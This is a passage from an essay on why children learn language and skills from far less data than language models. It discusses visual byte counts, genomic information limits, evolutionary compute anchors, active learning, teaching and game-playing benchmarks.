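Raw byte counts also include a lot of repetition. A high-quality YouTube stream runs at roughly 8 million bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Uncompressed video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second, takes 1.5 billion bits per second. Compression can therefore remove more than 99% of the data with little visible loss, mostly because each frame closely resembles the one before it and neighbouring pixels are similar. Text can be compressed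 less. A token is about four characters long and English carries only about one bit per character, so a token stored in two bytes (16 bits) holds around 4 bits of information.

If we divide LeCun's first total for the video by 190 and the text by four, each comes to about 6 × 10^12 bytes. This is only a rough illustration. The retina has already compressed the signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve, so the signal has less redundancy left than raw video. But a small child also spends much of the day looking at the same few rooms and faces, and a video compressor that works on a few seconds at a time cannot exploit that repetition.

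Other visual data are useless because nobody could predict them. When a bottle falls into water, a child can learn to expect a splash but not the path of each droplet. Compression does not remove this random detail, which takes as many bits as meaningful detail. LeCun himself argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a learner should find a representation that discards whatever it cannot predict. His byte count includes all of that detail, so it is a poor measure of how much data a child can use.

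The byte count shows that children don't learn from words alone. At around eight or nine months, before they can talk, infants work out from watching objects and dropping toys that unsupported objects fall. LeCun mainly wants to show that text is a poor source of this kind of knowledge, which doesn't require the two totals to match. The further conclusion that people are no more sample-efficient than language models would require most of the visual bytes to contribute to the skills being compared.

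### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, reach a far smaller number by measuring what people do with their senses. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes will occur. The choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke doesn't count.

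Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes recalled 1,467 of them, or about 5 bits per second. The fastest memorizer of a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits per second. Rates for reading and recognizing objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits per second, so the figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

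A person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would take in under 4 gigabytes. At the same rate, 13 years of 16-hour days would give about 3 × 10^9 bits. The training text of Motif 3 holds 5 × 10^13 bits at 4 bits per token, about 4 OOMs more. This is close to the gap in words, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Zheng and Meister calculate their rate for language tasks by counting words and multiplying by the information in each one.

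One objection is that people learn much without being aware of it, and a memory contest would miss this learning. Zheng and Meister respond by estimating how much information such learning involves, using an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw only edges within about 20 degrees of the vertical, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly adapted. The natural world contains edges at all angles, a range of 180 degrees, while the kittens saw a range of only 40. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other statistics of natural scenes are similarly simple, and they are much the same across the visual field, so the brain need not learn them separately for each part.

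This reply fails because a conclusion can contain far less information than the evidence needed to reach it. Finding out whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time takes a few hundred flips, but the answer is a single bit. The kittens may likewise have needed weeks of visual input to acquire their 2 bits. Sample efficiency concerns the evidence a learner receives. For a language model we count every token in the training text, including the many that barely change its parameters, so a fair count for humans must include more than what they retain or act on. The 10 bits per second are best taken as an estimate of how much people deliberately extract and use, which may be much less than the amount that shapes their brains.

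### Learners without sight or hearing

People born blind receive little or no data through the optic nerves, yet many grow up with fluent language and go on to skilled intellectual work. This suggests that the bytes counted for vision are not what makes human learning possible.

Blind children even learn words about vision. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind three-year-old who raised her hands when told to "look up", whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. For her, "look" meant exploring with the hands, a sensible meaning she had worked out from how people used the word and from her own sense of touch.

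Language cannot fully replace visual data, however. When Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals, the two groups agreed well about shape but much less about colour, although colour is easy to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer appearance largely from the kind of animal. Knowledge that depends on visual data is still a small part of what an educated adult knows.

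Blindness also leaves other senses intact. The two auditory nerves have roughly 60,000 fibres, and at LeCun's original rate of 10 bytes per second per fibre they would deliver 3 × 10^13 bytes in four years. This is about a thirtieth of his visual total but still slightly more than the text of Motif 3, and touch adds more. Blind learners therefore show that raw bytes can fall by more than an order of magnitude with no comparable loss of general ability, although they do not prove that people can manage on a small number of bytes. This makes raw bytes a poor measure of the data that language and reasoning require.

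Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth acquire sign language on about the same schedule as hearing children acquire speech, so language does not depend on sound. But many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and they may see very little language in their early years, although they receive as much visual data as other children. Some of them invent gesture systems with a simple structure, which suggests that children bring something to language besides the data. Without early access to a full language, though, they often have lasting difficulties with grammar, even after a quadrillion bytes of ordinary visual experience.

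How well people learn a language depends on the age at which they start as well as the number of words they receive, so a word count is only a rough guide to what a child needs. The psychologist Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades, and found that those who had learned it from birth had a better command of its grammar than those who had started after the age of 12. For language, a word count is still a much better guide than bytes, and by that measure the human advantage is 4 to 5 OOMs. For skills such as clearing a table or catching a ball, a word count is nearly irrelevant, and no one has established how much of the sensory stream a child uses to learn them.

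## What evolution supplies before learning begins

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model usually starts from random numbers. Comparing a training run with one human lifetime may therefore be unfair, because training also has to produce what evolution gave the brain. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most of the data behind an animal's abilities came from the lives of its ancestors and reached it through its genes, and he suggests that we might as well rename the supervised training of neural networks "supervised evolution". If he is right, the figures of 10^24 FLOP and 100 million words for human learning omit the computation and data that evolution used.

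### Innate knowledge in newborn animals

Animals can do some things without learning them. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. In Zador's best example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds the examples of turtle hatchlings that head for the sea and human fetuses that recognize face-like shapes.

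This evidence is weaker for people. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning, and his human examples mostly concern what catches an infant's attention. Innate structure also often only prepares an animal to learn. Rats have "place cells", neurons that each become active in a particular spot, which form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to form a map is innate, but what the map contains depends on where the pup goes.

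Zador says that LeCun and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton think children learn mostly from unlabelled sensory data. He replies that a colt has no time for this, however clever its learning algorithm. A child does have time, though. The age at which an ability appears doesn't settle whether it is learned or innate. Infants take months to expect unsupported objects to fall, which LeCun puts down to learning. But Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the draft report behind the lifetime anchor, lists intuitive physics among the "baked-in priors" that babies may have from evolution. Both could be partly right, and an ability can also mature late without much learning, just as teeth come in late. Even *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, says that researchers still hotly debate how important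 innate structure is for language.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a way around this dispute in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, so people may be good at these because they inherit elaborate knowledge. Programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it in the same way. Sutskever argues that if people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, they probably have a better general method of learning.

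Sutskever's argument against inherited knowledge of algebra is a good one. It is less conclusive about general assumptions that might also help with algebra, such as that the world consists of separate objects with stable properties. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds. A better method of learning would itself come from evolution, so the argument concerns what we inherited and doesn't show that we inherited little.

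### What fits in the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so Zador calculates that 10^14 synapses would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. That figure leaves out the strength of each synapse. Many connections are local, but even if each synapse could connect only to one of 10,000 nearby cells, the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. By contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a table of possible connections in the roundworm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds 2 × 10^8, about 2,000 times as much.

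Much of the human genome also appears to do nothing useful. Geneticists estimate the functional part by looking for stretches where natural selection has removed harmful changes. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) puts these at 253 million base pairs, or about 63 megabytes. According to *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), a comparison of 240 mammal species raised the estimate to about 13% of the genome, or nearly 100 megabytes. The ENCODE project arrived at 80%, but *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* explains that it counted any region with certain kinds of biochemical activity. The part that concerns the brain is smaller than the functional total, since some functional DNA builds livers and bones. It is hard to separate because brain cells use many of the same genes as other cells.

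A language model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 300 times the 63 megabytes. A newborn cannot have inherited the equivalent of such a model unless the useful part of a trained network can be compressed several hundredfold.

### Compressing a network through a small generator

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". Since the genome cannot list the connections, it must contain rules for making them. Short rules can specify large networks. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. But a grid is not much use, and Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could produce a network that already has a skill.

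Each neuron in an ordinary artificial network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the marker molecules of real cells. A much smaller network, the generator, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying the generator to every pair that can connect sets every connection strength in the large network.

To find a good generator, the researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the generator to reproduce the resulting weights. They replaced the large network's weights with the generator's approximation and repeated the process, 500 times in the experiment on handwritten digits. This favours weights that perform the task and have a short description.

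| Task | Weights and biases in large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | – |

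Random guessing scores 10% on the first two tasks, so compression preserved most of the skill. The generated networks started further along the same learning curve but did not learn any faster afterwards. This head start is a weaker advantage than the one people seem to have.

The results for new tasks were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. A network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass over the data instead of 20, as quickly as a network that started with a full copy of the trained weights. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the copied version in 4.8. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Apparently, the early layers contained features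 common to many images, while the last ones were specific to the original task.

The largest compression here is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, while the brain needs nearly six. The procedure also feeds trained weights back into the generator, an advantage evolution lacks because what an animal learns does not rewrite its genes. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that comes closer to biology. They used an evolutionary method to adjust only the probabilities of connections between cell types, and the resulting networks could control movement. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that generated networks matched directly trained ones on two tasks and had far more compressible weights. All of these tasks are much narrower than the range of things a child can do, so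 it remains unclear how much ready-made skill 60 or 100 megabytes could hold.

### How a few bits can save a lot of data

Byrnes thinks that the genome mostly holds instructions for learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares it to the source code for training a program to play Pac-Man. A human lifetime corresponds to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained program. Source code of this kind is short because it doesn't include what the program learns during training.

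A short genome could specify the brain's architecture and learning rules without encoding particular facts about the world. The architecture is which regions the brain has and how they connect. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, so one basic design may serve for both. The learning rules could fit in a short genome because the same few formulas for changing a synapse can apply at trillions of synapses.

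Reward signals can also have short specifications. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns during life and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learning part's goals and rewards. For instance, a crude detector for face-like shapes and a reward for looking at them would lead an infant to collect plenty of data on faces. In an interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that the brain's reward functions explain more of its abilities than its architecture does.

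The genome must also encode a developmental programme to build all this. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) proposes that dividing cells pass on patterns of gene activity that guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations, so the brain's growth produces much of the map they follow. Finally, the genome has room for some fixed behaviours, such as digging a particular kind of burrow. Each of these saves an animal from having to learn one behaviour, whereas a better learning rule helps with everything it learns.

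A few built-in bits can save a learner a disproportionate amount of data. Zador illustrates why with curves. A straight line is determined by two points, and a polynomial of degree *k*, which has *k* + 1 adjustable numbers, is determined by *k* + 1 points. A learner that has to allow for any degree up to 1,023 needs 1,024 points to be sure of the curve, because with fewer points some other curve also fits. There are 1,024 possible degrees, counting zero, so 10 bits are enough to tell the learner the correct one. If the degree is one, the learner then needs only two points. A learner that preferred the lowest degree that fits would also do well, but that preference has to be built in, and it too takes few bits to specify.

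Convolutional networks, which process images, use the same trick. In the fully connected digit network above, each hidden unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, with perhaps nine weights, at every position in the image. Specifying this takes a line of code, and it reduces the training data the network needs because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

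The genome's size limits how much knowledge evolution could pass on, but it puts no comparable limit on how much data that knowledge could save a learner. The genome is too small for a newborn to be a pretrained model, but evolution could still have given the newborn a head start in the form of very good priors.

### The cost of finding the algorithm and the cost of using it

Cotra estimated how much computation evolution used to find those priors. Animals with neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at a time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, which gives 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. This total, the evolution anchor, is 17 orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human lifetime.

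This figure should not be included in the computation required for human learning, because each child uses the results of evolution's search without repeating it. Developers could do the same with an algorithm once they had it. We already count machine learning this way. The researchers who invented the transformer tried designs that failed, but nobody adds the computation used on those designs to the training compute of every later model. In Byrnes's comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, and a lifetime corresponds to a single training run. The evolution anchor is therefore relevant to how hard it might be to discover an algorithm as good as the brain's, but not to how much computation that algorithm uses.

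The estimate is probably too high even as a measure of how difficult discovery is. Cotra points out that population sizes depended on how many animals an environment could feed, not on how many a search needed, and that luck often decided which animals survived. Training AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP. That is less than one second of evolution by her estimate, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. Engineers also search differently from evolution. As Pope explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, they use small experiments to prepare a large training run, rather than dividing their compute among millions of tiny runs with slightly different designs.

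Other considerations would raise the estimate. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. One commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* suggests a graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures, which comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s and would raise the total by only half, but a more detailed world could take much more compute. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that anyone making this calculation must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth may have been lucky, and a typical search could take far longer.

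Cotra also considered a smaller search, the genome anchor, in which developers would have to find only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. She doubted it because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. On her assumptions, training a small model, far less powerful than a mouse's brain, to pick up a new video game within an hour would have cost only about $2.25 million, but nobody had managed this by 2020. However, her forecast for progress in algorithms was too pessimistic. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the roughly 30% a year that she and a later model assumed with an estimate of about 200% from data for 2020 to 2025. That shows how fast researchers can improve familiar methods, but finding the brain's method might be a different kind of problem.

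The objection still has some force where engineers cannot write an inherited prior into a program. If they don't know how to specify intuitive physics, for example, a model has to learn it, and Cotra notes that this could require extra training at the start. But developers could save the weights and reuse them, so they would not have to repeat that training for every model. Distillation raises the same question of whether to count the first training run.

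The distinction also weakens Cotra's argument that companies would already have produced transformative AI if the lifetime anchor were right. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes answers that companies can't run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered, even if it would need little compute.

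## Why people need few examples: choosing, acting and being taught

Children help choose what they learn from by asking what things are called and pulling toys apart, and adults choose examples for them, as when they hold up a ball and say "ball". Learners can get far more from well-chosen examples than from random ones, so part of the human advantage of 4 to 5 OOMs in words may come from better data rather than a better learning rule. A model that used the brain's exact learning rule but trained on random web pages might not match a child's results.

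### One boundary, three ways to find it

Suppose a learner has to find a hidden boundary on a line from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Points to the left of the boundary are labeled "no" and points to the right are labeled "yes". *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to find the boundary.

If the examples fall at random, the learner knows only that the boundary lies between the rightmost "no" and the leftmost "yes". With *n* examples, this gap is about 1/*n* wide, so the task takes on the order of 1,000 examples. In active learning, the learner chooses which points to ask about. It can start at 0.5 and then ask about the middle of whichever half remains. Each answer halves the gap, so ten answers shrink it 1,024-fold. A teacher who knows the boundary is at 0.3 needs only two examples, such as a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005.

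The learner accepts any boundary that fits the labels each time, so the improvement from 1,000 examples to two comes entirely from the data.

Random examples do badly because most of them fall where the learner already knows the answer. On average, only about 13 of the first 1,000 fall inside the gap and narrow it. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits, just enough to pick out one position in 1,000, so no choice of ten questions can do much better than that. The teacher avoids this limit by putting information into the positions of the examples. Specifying a position to four decimal places takes about 13 bits, so two taught examples can carry more information than ten answers. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of the amount of data when someone has chosen the examples.

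Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define a general measure called the teaching dimension. Each rule the learner might have to learn has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits it and no other rule. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists. Each list has to work for any learner that chooses a rule fitting the examples, which prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code.

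A teacher who knows how the learner works can give shorter lessons. The support vector machine, a standard algorithm, places a flat boundary midway between the nearest "yes" and "no" examples. Two examples are enough to teach it any such boundary, even in a space of 1,000 dimensions. But the teacher has to choose the examples, and Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which has no known fast solution in general.

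### When choosing saves little

Binary search finds the boundary quickly because each answer rules out half the remaining possibilities. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that a small change to the problem can remove this advantage. Suppose the "yes" points instead fill one short interval, a thousandth of the line long, which could be in any of 1,000 places. A "no" rules out only one place, so the learner needs about 500 questions on average to find the interval. If the interval covers a quarter of the line, about four random questions will find a point inside it, and binary search can then locate both ends.

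| What the learner must find | Random examples | Self-chosen questions | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| An interval covering a quarter of the line | on the order of 1,000 | about 24 | 4 |
| An interval covering a thousandth of the line | about 1,000 | about 500 | 4 or fewer |

Many other problems resemble the short interval. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, explain that when all labels are correct, active learning is essentially no better in the worst case than learning from random examples, for most of the nontrivial families of rules that theorists study. The worst case can be rare, as it is with intervals, and a little help can remove it. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) lets the learner also ask for a counterexample to its current guess. If the learner guesses that every point is a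 "no", it gets back a point inside the interval, which saves it some 500 questions. A parent who corrects a child's mistake gives similar help.

Wrong labels also reduce the benefit of choosing. If each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, the learner can keep a probability for every possible position of the boundary and ask about the point that has half the probability on each side. *Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues) gives formulas for how well this can work. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a version of the method is guaranteed to reach an average error of 0.001 within 68 questions, while random examples need at least 270. When 40% are wrong, the method is guaranteed to reach that error within about 1,500 questions and random examples need at least about 1,450, so choosing no longer has a proven advantage at this level of accuracy.

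The learner may have no rule that fits the data perfectly. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that choosing which examples to label still helps with every family of rules, and that the saving depends on how often the best available rule is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the main term in the number of labels falls roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. This saving is large, but it no longer grows without limit as the learner seeks more accuracy. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, recovers exponential savings by letting the learner decline to answer in uncertain cases, for a small penalty.

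All of these results count only labels, but learners also use unlabelled data. Dasgupta's learner collects about 1,000 unlabelled points and then requests labels for ten of them to find the boundary. This is valuable when labels are expensive, such as when a doctor has to interpret medical scans. A language model gets its labels free, because the next token in the text is the label. It could still skip text it can already predict, but this mainly saves training compute, and deciding what to skip uses some of the compute saved.

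### How well people choose

Castro and colleagues tested 33 students on the boundary problem, using computer-generated "alien eggs" that ranged from spiky to smooth. They told the students that spiky eggs usually hatch snakes and smooth ones usually hatch birds. The students had to find the shape at which the outcome changes. One group of 13 saw random eggs, and another group of 14 chose which egg to hatch next. Each student completed five sessions of 45 eggs, in which between 0% and 40% of the outcomes were wrong.

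When few outcomes were wrong, students who chose their own eggs did clearly better than those who saw random eggs. Their error fell exponentially, as it does in binary search, but more slowly than is theoretically possible. When 40% of outcomes were wrong, they did no better than the random group. Six more students watched eggs chosen by an algorithm, and they did better than the students who chose for themselves when many outcomes were wrong.

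The students therefore chose examples sensibly, but not as well as a short program did. They also learned less from random examples than a good algorithm would, which is evidence against the idea that people have a learning rule that is better at everything. However, they could barely distinguish shapes less than 0.06 apart on the scale from 0 to 1, so some of the shortfall was due to eyesight rather than learning.

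Choosing examples can also help even when the examples are the same. Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis let some people choose examples of a simple category and showed the same examples to others in the same order. Those who chose learned more. One likely reason is that people choose examples to test their own current guess, and someone watching may have a different guess. An example's usefulness depends on what the learner already believes, so no single ranking of the examples in a dataset can suit every learner.

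### Acting on the world

Active learning needs fewer examples, but some questions can't be answered with any number of passive observations. Suppose two lights, A and B, are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. A might control B, B might control A, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce the same pattern, so watching the lights for longer would not show which one is real.

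Switching A on by hand can show whether A controls B. If it does, B will come on 90% of the time, and otherwise half the time. B would come on in all ten of ten trials with a probability of 35% if A controls B, and 0.1% if it doesn't. Ten such trials are therefore strong evidence that A controls B. The gain over observation cannot be expressed in orders of magnitude, because no number of observations could settle the question.

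Larger systems do not need many more experiments. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that log2(*N*) + 1 experiments are enough to work out how *N* variables affect one another, if the experimenter can randomize many variables at once and there are no hidden common causes. For 1,000 variables this is about 11 experiments, although each may need many trials. Passive observation can also reveal some causal directions when there are three or more variables.

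Infants seem to experiment too. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy car that appeared either to pass through a solid wall or to hover in mid-air. When the infants then played with the car, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on something, which tests whether it is solid, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it, which tests whether it falls.

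Movement may also help an animal make sense of what it sees. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They kept most of the kittens in darkness for the first weeks of life, then put each pair in a carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around. Levers moved the other kitten in the same way, but it rode in a basket that kept its feet off the floor. The walls had the same striped pattern throughout, so the two kittens saw nearly the same things.

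After some weeks, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when carried towards a surface and stepped away from an apparent drop. The passengers did neither reliably, though they recovered after about two days of moving freely in a lit room. Both groups would have received about the same amount of visual data, but the passengers lacked any connection between their own steps and the changes in what they saw.

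This result is weaker evidence for the importance of movement than it first appears, because the passengers had little reason to pay attention to a view they could not affect. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens unable to walk around still learned to avoid a drop if they had something interesting to watch. Movement may therefore help partly by directing attention, which a learner could also direct in other ways.

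Language models can learn the results of many experiments from text without doing them, because people write down what happened when they flipped a switch or took a drug. A model trained on text is at a disadvantage mainly when nobody has done the experiment or recorded the result, as with much of what a toddler learns from handling objects.

### Being taught

A teacher cannot always help much if the learner doesn't take into account that they are being taught. Goldman and Kearns give an example that we can picture as a row of 1,000 switches, at most one of which is broken. To teach that switch 412 is broken, the teacher only has to demonstrate that switch. But to teach that they all work, the teacher has to demonstrate all 1,000, because a learner who has seen 999 of them work still couldn't rule out that the last is broken.

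Learners who know that the teacher is trying to help can learn from what the teacher leaves out. For example, if a switch were broken, the teacher would show it to them, so if the teacher shows them nothing, they can conclude that every switch works. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes a formal version of this reasoning. The teacher and learner first set aside every rule that takes one example to teach, which covers all the cases with a broken switch. The only remaining possibility is that every switch works, so the teacher can convey it with no examples.

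Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths developed a model of how people reason in this way, called pedagogical sampling. The teacher tends to choose whatever data *d* would make the learner most confident in the correct hypothesis *h*. The learner knows this and works backwards:

P(learner believes *h* after seeing *d*) ∝ P(teacher would show *d* if *h* were true) × P(*h*)

An ordinary learner would use the probability of meeting *d* by chance in place of the first term on the right. For example, suppose that an adult makes a toy squeak, and that a child initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy also does other things. If the adult is a knowledgeable teacher who would leave out any other functions only 10% of the time, the child should become 91% confident that there are none. If the adult made the toy squeak by accident, which is about as likely whether or not the toy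 does other things, the child should stay at 50%.

Elizabeth Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this prediction with 85 preschoolers and a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. For one group, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked and then made it squeak. Other children saw her discover the squeak by accident, saw her break off right after demonstrating it, or saw no demonstration. Children in the first group played for less time and found fewer of the other functions than the others did. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing an adult teach another adult.

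The children in the first group made a reasonable inference, but it was wrong because the teacher had withheld information. The assumption that makes teaching so efficient also makes learners depend on how much the teacher knows and shares.

Most people learn most of what they know from others. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people lived on. The explorers probably prepared it incorrectly, which left in a substance that destroys vitamin B1. A recipe that takes a minute to explain can pass on what people learned through generations of sometimes fatal trial and error.

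Human children may be especially good at using this store of knowledge. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, but the children were far better at learning from others. This suggests that much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees know comes from learning from others, although two-year-olds' brains still have a lot of development left.

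Culture explains less of the gap between people and language models. A model is trained on far more human writing than any person reads, so a lack of inherited knowledge cannot be the reason it needs 100,000 times as many words. If culture contributes to the gap, it would have to be because children receive knowledge in a better order, or in a form better suited to what they already know.

Children may not need deliberate teaching to learn language. Among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated that adults and older children address young children for less than a minute per daylight hour. Tsimane children still become fluent, apparently after hearing much less speech tailored to them than the Denver children did.

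### Learning a video game in two hours

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and machines play the same game and both generate their own data by acting. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported that a program called DQN matched or approached the scores of a professional tester on about half of 49 Atari games. DQN played each game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, while the tester practised each one for around two hours.

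Pedro Tsividis and colleagues found in 2017 that ordinary people make rapid progress on Atari games within 15 minutes. In one game, Frostbite, people did better at the start if they had read the manual or watched a skilled player for two minutes, so some of this speed can come from being taught.

People also know what ladders and keys are for before they start playing a game. Rachit Dubey and colleagues designed a simple game, then changed its graphics to make such knowledge useless. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, up from about two. Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster in this game. That speedup is a large part of the advantage that a naive comparison would credit to the human learning rule.

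Machines later closed most of the gap without that knowledge. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a program that played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. Its median score was slightly above the human reference, and its overall performance was close to that of DQN trained on 500 times as much data. EfficientZero learns a model of how the game responds to its actions, uses the model to plan ahead, and reuses its past experience many times. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 raised the median to about 1.3 times the human reference.

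Sample efficiency improved by 2.7 OOMs in six years, which shows that a large gap can close quickly. But EfficientZero did much worse than its median on some games, and scored almost nothing in Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards. It also uses far more compute per frame than DQN, so compute efficiency improved by less than 500-fold.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues presented EMPA, a program that learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people. It assumes from the start that a game consists of objects that interact according to rules, and it seeks out interactions it has not yet seen. The researchers gave it a description of the objects, so it did not have to learn to see. Its speed comes from combining strong priors with well-chosen data, and the same may be true of people.

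### A teacher for a small language model

Mayer Martins and colleagues tested whether feedback from a teacher could replace some of the text a language model needs. They first trained a small model on 90 million words, repeated up to ten times. The small model then wrote 331,200 short stories, all from the same opening. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated each story for readability, coherence and creativity. They then used reinforcement learning to train the small model to earn higher ratings, with a bonus for length.

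A model trained on 90 million words and then given this feedback wrote better stories, according to the teacher's ratings, than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The researchers counted the feedback stage as 1 million words of input and concluded that it was equivalent to 410 million words of ordinary training.

The comparison makes the saving look larger than it is. The extra 410 million words were further passes over the same text, so the experiment does not show that feedback replaced hundreds of millions of new words. The same teacher also provided the rewards and graded the results, which favours the model trained on those rewards. On BabyLM, a set of tests for models trained on small datasets, most scores did not change. The exception was a test of tracking objects through a story, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

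Feedback also came too early for some models. One that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories that were hardly better, probably because it almost never wrote anything the teacher could reward. The feedback stage took 20 GPU hours because the model had to write 20 million words of stories, whereas reading 900 million words took less than 10. The method improved sample efficiency but reduced compute efficiency, even without counting the computation used to train the teacher.

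### Better data and the human benchmark

Software headroom includes gains from better data, so it includes whatever a machine could save by choosing examples, experimenting or learning from a teacher. But the demonstrated level of 100 million words for a child also reflects help from other people and the child's own choices about what to explore, as well as the brain itself. Nobody has measured how much of the 100,000-fold gap comes from good data, but if they account for a factor of 10, the brain's priors and learning rule account for at most a factor of 10,000.

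This makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Someone estimating headroom might start with the full human advantage and then add 1 or 2 OOMs for better training data. But the human advantage already includes some of that improvement, because children learn from good data, so only data better than a child's would add to the total.

Teaching requires a teacher who already knows the answer, a limit that a better learning rule would not have. The teacher can get by with two examples only because they know where the boundary is. When nobody knows the answer, as in new scientific research, a learner has to find it by asking questions and doing experiments. Each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit, and if the problem resembles the short interval, even the best choice of experiments may not reduce the number needed by much.

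## How well machines learn from small datasets

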